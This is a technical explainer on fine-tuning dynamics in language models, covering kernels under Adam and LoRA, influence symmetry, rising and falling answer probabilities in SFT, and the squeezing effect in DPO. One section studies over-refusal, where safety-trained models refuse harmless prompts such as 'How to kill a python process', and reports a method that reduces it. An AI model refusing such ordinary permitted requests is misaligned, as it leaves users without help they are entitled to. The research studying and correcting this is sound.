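Adam gives parameters with small gradients more weight than the plain inner product does. Two examples may therefore influence each other much more strongly under Adam if they share many parameters with small gradients but few with large ones.

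Early in training, with a small learning rate, Adam behaves roughly as if it used only the sign of each gradient and moved every parameter by the same amount. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, derived the kernel for this case, which is the inner product of the observed example's gradient with the signs of the training example's gradient.

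Suppose a model has just two parameters, and the gradient of the log-probability is (4, 1) for answer A and (1, −2) for answer B. The inner product of these gradients is 4 − 2 = 2, so a plain gradient step on either answer makes the other more likely. If the step uses only the sign of each gradient component, the effect depends on which answer is trained on. A step on B changes A's log-probability in proportion to 4 − 1 = 3, so A becomes more likely. A step on A changes B's log-probability in proportion to 1 − 2 = −1, so B becomes less likely.

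The sign version has a further complication in language models. With a single output, the sign of the gradient is the sign of the residual times the sign of the output's gradient, so the residual and the kernel can still be separated. With thousands of logits, they can't, because the update uses the sign of a sum, which isn't the sum of the signs. $K_P$ is a better description later in training, when the scaling factors change little from step to step, but it leaves out the gradients of earlier examples that Adam includes in each update. Malladi and colleagues also cite a finding by Littwin and Yang that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

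LoRA changes the kernel in another way. Call its two thin matrices $B$ and $C$, so that it adds $BC$ to the frozen weight matrix. Let $D_i(x)$ be the gradient of token $i$'s logit with respect to the full matrix. Apart from a constant scaling factor, that matrix then contributes

$$\big\langle D_i(x_o)\,C^\top,\; D_j(x_u)\,C^\top \big\rangle + \big\langle B^\top D_i(x_o),\; B^\top D_j(x_u) \big\rangle$$

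to the kernel, where the angle brackets mean that we multiply matching entries and add them up. In the usual set-up $B$ starts at zero and $C$ at random values. The part with $B$ is therefore zero at the first step, and the part with $C$ is a random projection of the full gradients, just like the one researchers use to save storage.

This helps explain why LoRA often works about as well as full fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues used such an argument to prove a bound on the difference between the two kernels. But the projection is coarse at the ranks developers use. At rank 16, the typical error for one weight matrix at one position is about a quarter of the product of the gradients' lengths, although errors in different matrices partly cancel. Pairs of examples that are strongly linked under full fine-tuning should mostly stay linked under LoRA, while weak links can change a lot.

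### When a fixed kernel can replace fine-tuning

If the kernel stayed the same throughout training and the outputs changed linearly with the parameters, one could calculate the kernel from the pretrained model and solve for the fine-tuned model's predictions without taking any gradient steps. Earlier work tried this on several image recognition tasks and came within six percentage points of the accuracy of real fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues tested it on 14 language tasks, mostly with at most a few dozen training examples per class. The tasks were classification problems with a handful of possible outputs, so the kernel for a pair of examples had only a few entries.

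The fixed kernel often performed well when the task was written as a fill-in-the-blank prompt, and in many of these cases it also described the course of fine-tuning. To classify a film review, for example, a developer can add "It was [blank]" to the text and compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" in the blank. The kernel did not perform well when the developer instead attached a new output layer to the model.

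Malladi and colleagues explain this by the size of the residuals. A pretrained model that can already fill in the blank fairly well has small residuals, so fine-tuning moves its parameters only a short way and the gradients change little. With a new, untrained output layer, the residuals start out large. Their proof covers the limit in which the model is infinitely wide and solves the task perfectly before fine-tuning.

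These experiments date from 2022 and used models that fill in blanks, so they are weak evidence about present-day models that write long answers. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) analysed how close fine-tuning stays to a linear approximation and ran their experiments with LoRA. They point out that fine-tuning did not always behave linearly even in the 2022 results, and that several other papers on linearised fine-tuning only assumed that the model would stay close enough to its starting point. They add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters and prove that it limits the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation, though the proof assumes a squared-error loss and the bound still grows with training time. The penalty makes fine-tuning more linear, but reduces performance if it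 is too strong, and the work doesn't establish that ordinary fine-tuning is linear.

Other recent papers give more support for the linear approximation. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) bases its method on the approximation and cites experimental support for it in pretrained language models. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel changed in size during fine-tuning but kept almost the same direction.

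### Is influence symmetric?

Zhang and colleagues prove that, to first order, if training on question A helps with question B, then training on question B helps equally with question A. This is because the change in one answer's log-probability is the learning rate times the inner product of two gradients, and an inner product is the same in either order.

The four-token example shows this symmetry. To first order, training on token 3 raises the log-probability of token 4 by 0.1425, and training on token 4 raises that of token 3 by the same amount. The exact increases are 0.113 and 0.124, so the symmetry is only approximate at this step size. It does not hold for probabilities. Token 4 rises from 5.0% to 5.6%, while token 3 rises from 10.0% to 11.3%, about twice as much in percentage points.

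The result also applies only to the answers used in training. In the digit classifier, it covers how training the four as "4" changes the probability of "9" for the image of a nine, and how training the nine as "9" changes the probability of "4" for the image of the four. It does not cover how much "4" rises on the nine compared with how much "9" rises on the four, because those changes involve different gradients. Ren found that the links between digits were not strictly symmetric and attributed this to differences in the residuals and centring matrices. That finding is compatible with the result because the two concern different quantities.

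Both steps must also start from the same parameters and use the same learning rate and gradient scaling. Plain gradient descent meets the scaling condition, and so does Adam's rescaling if its factors are the same for both steps. Sign-based steps do not, as the two-parameter example showed.

These conditions matter for how Zhang and colleagues use the theorem. They wanted to explain why training on reasoning sampled from a copy of the model damaged the older skill less than training on reasoning by GPT-4o. The original model already gave the sampled text a fairly high probability. They infer that earlier training on the older skill had raised that probability and that, by symmetry, training on the text should do relatively little damage to the older skill.

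The theorem compares two possible steps from the same starting point, but pretraining consists of a huge number of steps at other parameter values. To apply the theorem to pretraining, Zhang and colleagues assume that examples influence each other during fine-tuning much as they did during pretraining, which they call a reasonable hypothesis. We also can't tell from a high probability which pretraining examples produced it. The difference in damage is well supported, and Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in text-only models trained on mathematics, but symmetry alone doesn't explain it.

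### Refusals of harmless prompts

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies the kernel to a practical problem. Models trained to refuse harmful requests often start refusing harmless ones that look similar, such as "How to kill a python process". If the kernel between a harmful prompt and a similar-looking harmless one is large, one gradient step that raises the probability of "Sorry" after the first will tend to raise it after the second.

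The researchers measured the kernel norm at the first token for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless-looking prompts and 25 ordinary ones. It was high between harmful and harmless-looking prompts throughout safety training. They then added a short stage before safety training that pushed the model's features for these two kinds of prompt apart at a middle layer, while keeping the later layers frozen. The kernel norm between the two kinds fell substantially, while the norm for other pairs changed much less.

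The table compares the result with ordinary safety training and with the same training plus harmless-looking prompts and suitable answers. Compliance is the share of 1,319 harmless-looking prompts that the model answered. Safety is the share of responses to harmful prompts that another model judged safe. Quality is the percentage of comparisons won against the model with ordinary safety training, so 50 means the two models are equal.

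| Model and training | Compliance | Safety | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 34% | 95% | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmless-looking prompts added | 53% | 95% | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, separated first | 71% | 94% | 45.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary | 59% | 93% | 50.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, harmless-looking prompts added | 59% | 91% | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, separated first | 85% | 91% | 46.0 |

Separating the prompts first clearly reduced needless refusals with little loss of safety, though the answers got somewhat worse. It is less certain that the kernel was the reason. The extra stage changes the features in ways that could help for other reasons, and a rival method that edits the model's internal activations also reached 71% on Qwen2.5-7B, with a lower quality score of 35.7. The measured kernel also isn't quite the kernel of the training run, because it uses plain inner products, while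 the safety training used LoRA and a version of Adam.

The researchers also offer a proof that making the features less similar must reduce the kernel norm, but it has a gap. They show that a quantity A is less than B and that B is greater than C, then conclude that A is less than C, which doesn't follow. The support for the kernel explanation therefore comes from the measurements, in which the kernel norm and the needless refusals fell together.

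## Supervised fine-tuning: why untrained answers first rise and then fall

The calculations so far cover a single gradient step. To see what repetition alone does, we repeat the step from the four-token example, always training on token 3. We keep the layers below the output layer frozen and the learning rate fixed, so the kernel is identical at every step.

### Five steps with the same kernel

| Steps taken | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (trained) | Token 4 | Untrained tokens below this value rise next |
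|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.335 |
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.253 | 0.180 | 0.056 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 0.419 | 0.236 | 0.287 | 0.058 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.334 | 0.207 | 0.404 | 0.055 | −0.083 |
| 4 | 0.265 | 0.175 | 0.510 | 0.050 | −0.147 |
| 5 | 0.212 | 0.146 | 0.596 | 0.045 | −0.172 |

The probability of token 2 rises for one step and then falls to 0.146. The probability of token 4 rises for two steps and then falls to 0.045. Both end below where they started, so their change after the first step has the opposite sign from their change over all five steps, even though the kernel stays constant.

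The first step also poorly predicts how much the trained token, token 3, gains over many steps. The first-order estimate for one step is a rise of 0.6175 in log-probability. Extrapolating that rise would give the token a probability of about 2.2 after five steps and about 48 after ten, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. After ten actual steps, its probability is 0.81.

These predictions fail because the other two factors in the formula, the residual and the centring matrix, depend on the model's current probabilities and so change after every step. As token 3 becomes more probable, its entry in the residual shrinks toward zero, from −0.90 at the first step to −0.49 at the fifth, so the rise in its logit falls from 0.45 to 0.245 per step.

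The probabilities of the untrained tokens rise and then fall because of the centring matrix, which subtracts the probability-weighted average of all the logit changes from each token's own change. Token 4's logit falls by between 0.025 and 0.029 at each step, but the average rises from step to step. At the first step, token 1 has 60% of the probability and its logit falls sharply, so the average is −0.17. Token 4's logit falls by less than that, so its probability rises. By the fifth step, token 3 has 51% of the probability and its logit is rising, so the average is +0.07 and token 4's probability falls.

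In this example, no untrained token can rise once token 3 is the most probable. The table's last column is the sum of the squared probabilities minus the probability of the trained token. That sum is a weighted average of the probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest one. When the trained token is the most probable, the difference is therefore zero or negative.

The reversal also occurs without the exaggerated step size. Fifty steps of one-tenth the size take the probability of token 3 to about 0.57, token 2 to 0.15 and token 4 to 0.046, so the two untrained tokens still end below their starting values.

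### Tracking fourteen kinds of answer

Ren and Sutherland tracked the probabilities of untrained answers throughout supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They drew 5,000 training examples from each of two public data sets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. Each example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, but SFT used only the prompt and the preferred answer. They trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion, all small by present standards.

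With four examples per batch, one pass through the data takes 1,250 updates. Every 25 updates, they measured the log-probabilities of a fixed set of answers to 500 of the training prompts and averaged them for each kind of answer. A run of six passes, or 7,500 updates, gives about 300 points on each curve.

A model can give far too many answers to track, so the experiments covered 14 kinds that differ in how well they fit the prompt. The table shows the main results.

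| Answer tracked after a training prompt | Log-probability during SFT |
|---|---|
| The preferred answer, used for training | Rises throughout |
| The rejected answer | Rises slightly, then falls |
| Two rephrasings of the preferred answer by a GPT model | Rise slightly, then fall |
| The preferred answer to a question from the test set | Rises slightly, then falls |
| A random English sentence | Rises slightly, then falls |
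| The preferred answer to another training question | Rises throughout, but more slowly than the trained answer |
| The words of the preferred answer in random order | Falls throughout |
| The words of a random sentence in random order | Falls throughout |

Three of the other five kinds came from the model before fine-tuning: its own answer, its rephrasing of the preferred answer, and its rephrasing of the rejected answer. The remaining two were GPT rephrasings of the rejected answer. GPT rephrased both the preferred and rejected answers in two ways, once keeping the meaning but changing the words, and once keeping the form but changing the meaning.

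The changes in log-probability differ greatly in size. In one case, the trained answer's average rose from about −130 to −90. The average for random English sentences stayed within a range of only about five over the first three passes through Anthropic-HH. These sentences, about things like a purple cat dancing under the stars, never appeared in training, so it's surprising that they became more likely at all. The shuffled strings started well below −300, far lower than the ordinary answers, and fell further.

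The curves had similar shapes in the five models that Ren and Sutherland plotted side by side, although those for random sentences differed somewhat between Pythia and Qwen. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one model, but we can't infer from this whether models hundreds of times larger behave the same way.

The rejected answer, the most relevant case for developers, at first became more likely even though SFT never trained on it. Ren sees this as part of the reason SFT alone may not be enough to align a model with people's preferences, since early training raises many similar answers whether or not people like them. The effect also depends on how long training runs, so a developer who stops after one pass and another who stops after six may report opposite changes for the same answer.

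### Upward pull and downward pressure

Ren and Sutherland explain the rise and fall by two opposing effects. Training on an answer pushes up the probability of other answers that are similar to it under the kernel, much as training on a "4" raised the probability of "4" for the image of a nine. It also pushes down the probability of every other answer, because the probabilities must add up to one. At first the upward effect is stronger for rephrasings and even for random sentences, which are at least ordinary English. As the trained answer becomes more probable, the residual shrinks and the upward effect weakens, until the downward effect is stronger and these answers become less probable. Shuffled words are so unlike the trained answer that the upward effect on them is almost zero, and their probability falls from the start.

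Their comparison of rephrasings is good evidence for the pull. They used the decline of the model's original answer as a baseline, because that answer became less likely as fine-tuning moved the model away from its starting point. Rephrasings of the preferred answer declined more slowly than this baseline, while rephrasings of the rejected answer did not. When they trained a model on the rejected answers instead, rephrasings of the rejected answer declined a little more slowly than the baseline, and those of the preferred answer declined at the same rate as it. Both runs tracked the same kinds of answers, so the difference must come mainly from which answer the model trained on.

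The timing of the turn supports the same conclusion. On average, the probabilities of test-set answers started to fall later than those of random English sentences. Test-set answers are replies to questions or remarks, like the training answers, while the random sentences are mostly descriptions, so one would expect the test-set answers to get a stronger upward pull.

A further comparison separates the effect of training on a prompt from the effect of training on everything else. Each example appears in only one of the 1,250 updates in a pass, so the model takes 1,249 steps on other examples between two updates on the same one. Ren and Sutherland built a second set of prompts and answers in the same way from test data the model never saw. Comparing the curves by eye, they found the largest difference between seen and unseen data for the preferred answer itself, a smaller one for answers borrowed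 from other questions, and the smallest for the GPT rephrasings. This suggests that the rephrasings rose and fell largely because of training on other questions, and only partly because of training on the answer they rephrase.

They also noticed that rephrasings that kept an answer's form usually had higher log-probabilities than those that kept its meaning, and took this as a sign that SFT may be more sensitive to form than to meaning. This is weak evidence, since answers that are shorter or use more common words can have higher log-probabilities even before training. The size of the change during training would be a better test.

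### Why the pressure comes to dominate

The shrinking residual can't by itself explain why an untrained answer stops rising and starts to fall. In the one-step formula, the upward pull and the downward pressure both come from the same product of the residual, the kernel and the centring matrix. If every entry of the residual halves and nothing else changes, the predicted change in log-probability also halves but keeps its sign, so an answer that was rising would keep rising, only more slowly.

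Something else must therefore change, and in the four-token example it was the centring. As the trained token became more probable, its rising logit counted for more in the average. Tokens 2 and 4 also show that an answer's probability can rise at first even if the answer doesn't resemble the trained one.

Untrained answers may also rise and then fall because the residuals at different positions in a long answer can shrink at different rates. Suppose many training answers open with a friendly phrase and then give specific facts. The model may learn the opening within a few hundred updates, which would also make many other answers more likely. After that, the residuals at the opening are near zero, and most of the remaining update comes from the facts, which compete with the wording of other answers. The net effect on those other answers could then switch from raising their probability to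 lowering it. This explanation fits the curves, but averages over whole answers can't confirm it. Log-probabilities for each position would show whether the early rise comes from openings and other common phrases.

The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, but a whole answer's log-probability can rise a lot while the other answers lose practically nothing. For example, raising an answer's probability from $10^{-56}$ to about $10^{-39}$, a log-probability of −90, lowers the total probability of the others by only about $10^{-39}$. The competition that matters is between the possible next words at each position. If training raises "Canberra" from 0.5 to 0.8 after the words "It is", the other possible next words lose 0.3 between them.

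Once the observed answer has diverged from the trained one, this competition affects the rest of the observed answer only through the kernel. If the kernel between two partial answers were zero, training on one would not change the next-word probabilities after the other. So a general pressure could not explain the steady fall of the shuffled strings if the kernel were zero. The kernel is probably small but not zero. The feature vectors of different texts tend to point in broadly similar directions, so training on ordinary sentences can make ordinary next words a little more likely even in the middle of nonsense, which lowers the probability of the misplaced word that actually comes next.

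The measurements still hold, as does the evidence that similar answers get a pull. But "pull" and "pressure" are names for the positive and negative parts of one sum, and the formula doesn't guarantee that the negative part eventually outweighs the positive. Whether it does depends on how the residuals, the centring and, in a real network, the kernel change during the run.

### Borrowed answers and one kind of hallucination

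Of the untrained combinations, only those that pair a question with the answer to another training question kept rising in log-probability. Suppose the developer now trains the model on both capital-city questions, pairing question A, about Australia, with an answer about Canberra, and question B, about New Zealand, with an answer about Wellington. The experiments suggest that the answer about Wellington would also become steadily more probable as a response to question A, even though no training example pairs the two.

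Ren and Sutherland attribute the rise to two effects. Training on question A with its own answer slightly raises the probability of the answer about Wellington, because the two answers are similar. Training on question B also raises it, probably by more, because the model is learning that exact answer. Only the first effect raises the probability of an answer from the test set, which is why that probability eventually falls.

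They hypothesize that this could explain one kind of hallucination, in which a model answers a question with phrases or facts that belong to a different question. Ren later limited the explanation to one of the categories of hallucination defined by Ravichander and colleagues, which covers facts that were wrong in the training data or that the model takes out of context. Other hallucinations may have different causes.

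Ren illustrates the category with a programming request. A user asks for a Python function that uses the scikit-learn library to calculate the F1 score, a measure of a classifier's accuracy. The model's code imports a function called "fscore", which the library doesn't contain. The name could come from informal forum discussions, where it is acceptable shorthand, but importing it causes an error.

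The example shows what borrowing from the wrong context might look like, but the forum posts would have been part of pretraining, while the experiment tracked answers from a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples. Ren expects more borrowing when two prompts are alike, and suggests that a more explicit prompt, such as one that makes clear the user wants code that runs, might reduce it.

Teacher forcing is a more serious problem for the hypothesis. Suppose the answer to question B is "It is Wellington, which replaced Auckland as the capital in 1865", which has 20 tokens. When the software scores this answer after question A, by the fourth token the model already has the beginning of a sentence it saw in training, and it can predict the rest from memory whatever the question was.

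Suppose that, after question A, fine-tuning leaves the log-probabilities of the answer's first two tokens unchanged, lowers that of the next token, "Wellington", by 1, and raises those of the 17 tokens after it by 0.5 each. The log-probability of the whole answer then rises by 7.5, which on a training curve looks like a growing tendency to reuse that answer for question A. But the model now says "Wellington" in reply to question A only about a third as often as before, if that word starts out reasonably rare.

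The kernel gives a reason to expect something like this. Late in the borrowed answer, the two texts it compares differ only in the question, so a step on question B with its own answer should have a strong effect there. At the start of the answer, the two texts share much less. The rise in the borrowed answer's total may therefore come mostly from words the model would reach only after it had made the mistake.

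This doesn't refute the hypothesis. If the model generates "Wellington" by accident, it is more likely to continue with the borrowed sentence because it has learned the rest of it well, and that is also a form of hallucination. But the curves for whole answers don't show whether the model starts borrowed answers more often or only finishes them more faithfully.

### From the curves to generated text

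The log-probability curves can show changes much too small to notice in a sample of generated answers. A rise from −130 to −90 multiplies an answer's probability by about $2 \times 10^{17}$. For a 60-token answer, this raises the typical probability per token from about 11% to 22%. The model has learned a good deal about that text, but it would still almost never write it word for word.

It is also hard to infer how the model will behave from the fall in the rephrasings' probabilities, because the experiments track only a few of the possible rephrasings for each prompt. As with refusals, others with the same meaning may become more likely, including versions that mix the model's old wording with the style of the training data.

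Averaging over 500 prompts also hides whether each answer rises and then falls. The average would follow the same pattern if half the answers rose during the first pass and then stayed level, while the other half stayed level at first and fell later. The explanation by pull and pressure is about individual answers, so it would be more convincing with a count of how many rise and then fall.

Researchers could test the hallucination hypothesis directly by having the fine-tuned model write its own answers. They would generate many replies to each training question at several points in the run, and count how often a reply contains a distinctive phrase or fact from the answer to a different question. They would need the same count for the model before fine-tuning, because some answers share phrases by chance. If this borrowing increased along with the log-probability of borrowed answers, the log-probability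 curves would be a useful warning of it. If the count stayed flat while the curves rose, the most likely explanation would be that the model had memorised the endings of its training answers.

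## Lowering an answer's probability: the squeezing effect and preference optimisation

DPO and reinforcement learning, unlike SFT, also train the model to make some answers less likely. The one-step formula covers these negative gradients too, because they only reverse the sign of the residual.

### Reversing the four-token step

In the four-token example, a step on token 3 raised its probability from 0.10 to 0.18. The table shows the same step taken in the opposite direction, again with frozen features.

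| Token | Probability before | Logit change | First-order change in log-probability | Exact change in log-probability | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | +0.300 | +0.1325 | +0.1108 | 0.6703 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.125 | −0.0425 | −0.0642 | 0.2345 |
| 3 (lowered) | 0.10 | −0.450 | −0.6175 | −0.6392 | 0.0528 |
| 4 | 0.05 | +0.025 | −0.1425 | −0.1642 | 0.0424 |

Only token 1 becomes more probable. Tokens 2 and 4 lose probability even though their logits rise, because token 1's logit rises by more. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

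A negative gradient lowers the target's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability. The logit of the most probable other token therefore rises most. That token's probability grows relative to every other token's, so it must increase whatever the step size. The target is the only token whose logit falls, so its probability must decrease. Ren and Sutherland prove both results for a model with frozen features.

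They also describe three trends that they don't guarantee. Likely tokens tend to gain and unlikely ones to lose, and the squeezing is stronger when the distribution is more sharply peaked and when the target was already unlikely. We can see why by reversing the earlier test for which tokens rise. To first order, a token other than the target now gains probability if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_y$$

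where $p_y$ is the target's probability. If four tokens have a probability of 0.25 each, the right-hand side is zero and all three others rise. If one token has 0.97 and the rest have 0.01 each, lowering one of the rare tokens makes the right-hand side 0.93, so only the top token rises.

The next table shows what happens in the original example when a step of the same size lowers the probability of token 2, 3 or 4. The last three columns are in percentage points.

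| Token lowered | Its probability before | Gain of token 1 | Loss of the lowered token | Loss of the other two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 11.2 | 9.9 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 7.0 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 5.9 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

The other two tokens lose more probability when the target is rarer. When the step lowers token 4, their losses account for more than half of token 1's gain. In this example, the top token gains less when the target is rarer, because a rare token has little probability to lose, whereas Ren and Sutherland write that the top token gains more.

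If the step lowers the probability of token 1, the right-hand side is negative and the probabilities of all the other tokens rise. Ren and Sutherland think this partly explains why DPO tends to work better when the model being trained wrote both answers itself (on-policy data) than when they come from a fixed data set (off-policy data). A model's own answers consist mostly of tokens to which it gives high probability, so lowering their probability should cause less squeezing.

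They also simulated single steps that lowered one token's probability in a vocabulary of 50. When every token had a probability of about 0.02, the lost probability spread evenly over the others. They then used a distribution with a few likely tokens. Lowering the most likely token moved its lost probability to the next most likely one and left the rest almost unchanged. But lowering a token with a probability of about 0.00001 made the top token gain a great deal and all the others fall, including several that had been fairly likely. The lowered token had so little probability to begin with that nearly all of the top token's gain came from the other tokens.

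The positive gradient in SFT weakens as the target token's probability $p_y$ rises, but a negative gradient doesn't weaken as $p_y$ falls. The target's entry in the residual has size $1 - p_y$, which grows towards 1 as $p_y$ approaches 0, so something else has to limit the update.

### The residuals in DPO

In DPO that limit comes from the loss. Let $y^+$ be the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. The loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(b)$, where $\sigma(b) = 1/(1+e^{-b})$ and

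$$b = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. The quantity $b$ measures how much better the model separates the two answers than the reference model does. If we write $a$ for $\sigma(b)$ and apply the chain rule, we get a residual at each position of each answer:

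$$G^+ = \beta(1-a)\,(p - e_{y^+}), \qquad G^- = \beta(1-a)\,(p - e_{y^-})$$

Apart from the factor $\beta(1-a)$, these are the SFT residuals for the token at that position. The rejected answer's residual enters with the opposite sign, so the change at position $m$ of an observed answer is

$$\Delta \log p_m = -\eta\, A_m \Big(\sum_l K^+_{m,l}\,G^+_l - \sum_l K^-_{m,l}\,G^-_l\Big) + O(\eta^2)$$

where $K^+$ and $K^-$ compare the observed text with the preferred and the rejected answer.

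At the start of training the model equals the reference, so $b$ is 0 and $a$ is 0.5. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the preferred answer gains 30 in log-probability relative to the rejected one, $b$ rises to 3 and $a$ to about 0.95, so both residuals have less than a tenth of their initial weight. The push on a pair therefore fades once the model separates the two answers well, but it doesn't fade merely because the rejected answer has become unlikely.

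### Both answers fall

Ren and Sutherland ran off-policy DPO on the same 5,000-example data sets as before and again tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of answer. The preferred answer generally became more likely at first and then less likely. The rejected answer's log-probability fell faster, so the gap between the two kept growing, as the loss requires.

The probabilities of the other answers fell too, in an order that fits the kernel explanation. From fastest to slowest, the order was the rejected answer, its rephrasings, rephrasings of the preferred answer, and the preferred answer itself, whose probability training pushes up directly.

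Since all these answers became less likely, Ren and Sutherland looked for the ones that had become more likely. At each position, they gave the model the preferred answer up to that point and recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. For a 60-token answer, that would mean the top token's typical probability rose from about 15% to about 35%. The sum measures how peaked the predictions are. The top tokens don't form a text the model would write, because the model predicts each one from the preferred answer's words, not from the earlier top tokens. Ren found the same rise when the preceding text was a string of random words, so the sharpening was not limited to the training answers.

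In another comparison, Ren and Sutherland ran SFT first and then DPO with the same learning rate. The probabilities of nearly all the tracked answers fell much faster once DPO began, and faster after ten passes of SFT than after one. This fits the theory, since longer SFT leaves a more peaked distribution and makes rejected answers less probable. Even the probability of shuffled words, which resemble neither training answer, fell quickly.

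Ren explains the fall in the preferred answer's probability by counting updates. In each pass through the data, one update directly raises that probability. The same update lowers the probability of the rejected answer to that prompt, which should have a weaker effect on the preferred one. The updates on the other 4,999 examples each apply a negative gradient too, and their small squeezing effects add up. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on the relative size of these effects, which the log-probability curves do not measure separately.

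### Training on both answers first

If squeezing is worst for unlikely answers, developers could reduce it by making the rejected answers more likely before DPO starts. Ren and Sutherland tested this by including both the preferred and the rejected answers in the SFT data, then running DPO as usual. They used a Qwen1.5 model with 1.8 billion parameters and made two passes over the SFT data.

As predicted, the probabilities of the tracked answers fell more slowly during DPO than in the ordinary procedure, and the top tokens ended up less dominant. On the Anthropic-HH data, the probability of the top tokens even dropped when DPO began, presumably because some of them now belonged to the rejected answers.

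They then compared the two procedures on 1,000 test questions, with GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku as judges. The table shows how often each judge preferred the model trained on both answers.

| Passes of DPO | Win rate, GPT-3.5-Turbo | Win rate, Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, training on both answers made the model slightly worse, as expected, since annotators had rejected one of them. After DPO, the model trained on both answers won every comparison, though the 51.5% win rate is within sampling error of an even split. Both judges preferred the model trained for four passes to those trained for two or six.

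The results are stronger evidence that the remedy works than that it works by reducing squeezing. The larger SFT data set contains twice as many answers, which could help in other ways. Ren and Sutherland also excluded degenerate outputs, such as endless repetitions of "thank you for using me", from the comparison. They think squeezing probably causes these outputs and report fewer of them with the new procedure, so the win rates leave out a failure that the remedy was meant to reduce.

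### When the positive and negative steps cancel

So far the calculations have looked at the negative gradient alone, but DPO always pairs it with a positive one. Suppose a step in the four-token example raises token 2 and lowers token 3 by equal amounts after the same prompt. The predicted probabilities appear in both residuals with opposite signs, so they cancel:

$$\Delta z = 0.5\,(e_2 - p) - 0.5\,(e_3 - p) = 0.5\,(e_2 - e_3)$$

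Token 2's logit rises by 0.5, token 3's falls by 0.5, and the others don't change. The probability-weighted average of these changes is 0.075, and subtracting it from each gives first-order log-probability changes of −0.075, +0.425, −0.575 and −0.075. The most probable token now loses probability, and the ratio of token 1 to token 4 stays at exactly 12, so there is no longer any squeezing.

DPO meets these conditions whenever both answers are a single token, because the two residuals share the factor $\beta(1-a)$. With frozen features, the preferred token then gets the largest logit change, so it can't become less likely. Yet in the DPO experiments, preferred answers became less likely and predictions became more peaked.

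*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin et al., 2024) noted this conflict and argued that the one-step account of squeezing is insufficient. Ren and Sutherland had also acknowledged the cancellation, but expected squeezing to outweigh it when the two texts differ.

Ren's reply in the thesis develops that point. For example, the preferred answer might be "It is Wellington" and the rejected answer "It might be Auckland". The model predicts the second word of both answers from the same context, "It", so the squeezing from "might" cancels there. From the third word on, the contexts differ, because one starts with "It is" and the other with "It might". The less similar the contexts are, the less the effects of training on the two answers cancel.

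To estimate how much of the negative step's push towards likely tokens remains, suppose the model predicts the same probabilities after both partial answers, and their feature vectors have equal length and a cosine of 0.61, the average for different texts in Pythia-2.8B. After the rejected partial answer, 39% of that push remains. After the preferred partial answer, the positive step has the stronger effect, so 39% of its push away from likely tokens remains. In a third context, equally similar to both, the two pushes cancel. Ren's reply is therefore incomplete, because the top tokens gained probability even after the preferred answer's own words and after random words.

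Ren also simulates many steps. The simulation uses a bigram model, which predicts each token from the previous one alone, with a vocabulary of 16 tokens and random, frozen features. The training data are a positive and a negative sequence of equal length, with every token drawn uniformly at random. Positive steps alone flattened the model's predictions. When Ren added negative steps of equal strength, the predictions became much more peaked, with most of the probability after each token going to one or a few others. Ren concludes that positive gradients scatter probability and negative gradients concentrate it, so one-step squeezing accumulates.

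The simulation shows that paired steps can sharpen predictions over a long run, but squeezing may not be the cause. Both sequences in a pair come from the same uniform distribution, so on average the positive and negative steps cancel exactly, including the part that squeezes. Only the differences between individual random draws remain. As these differences build up, they spread the logits apart, and the softmax turns widely spread logits into peaked probabilities. With positive steps alone, a steady pull towards the uniform distribution of the data keeps the spread small. If this explanation is right, the sharpening comes from accumulation over many steps and can't be predicted from the average first step.

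### Likelihood displacement

Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls even though training has reduced the loss. This can be harmless, for example if the probability moves to answers with the same meaning. They call it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse answers, such as ones with the opposite meaning.

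To test whether long answers or large data sets cause the problem, they removed both. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Some of the tokens that gained most |
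|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", another spelling of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other spellings of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other spellings of "sure" |

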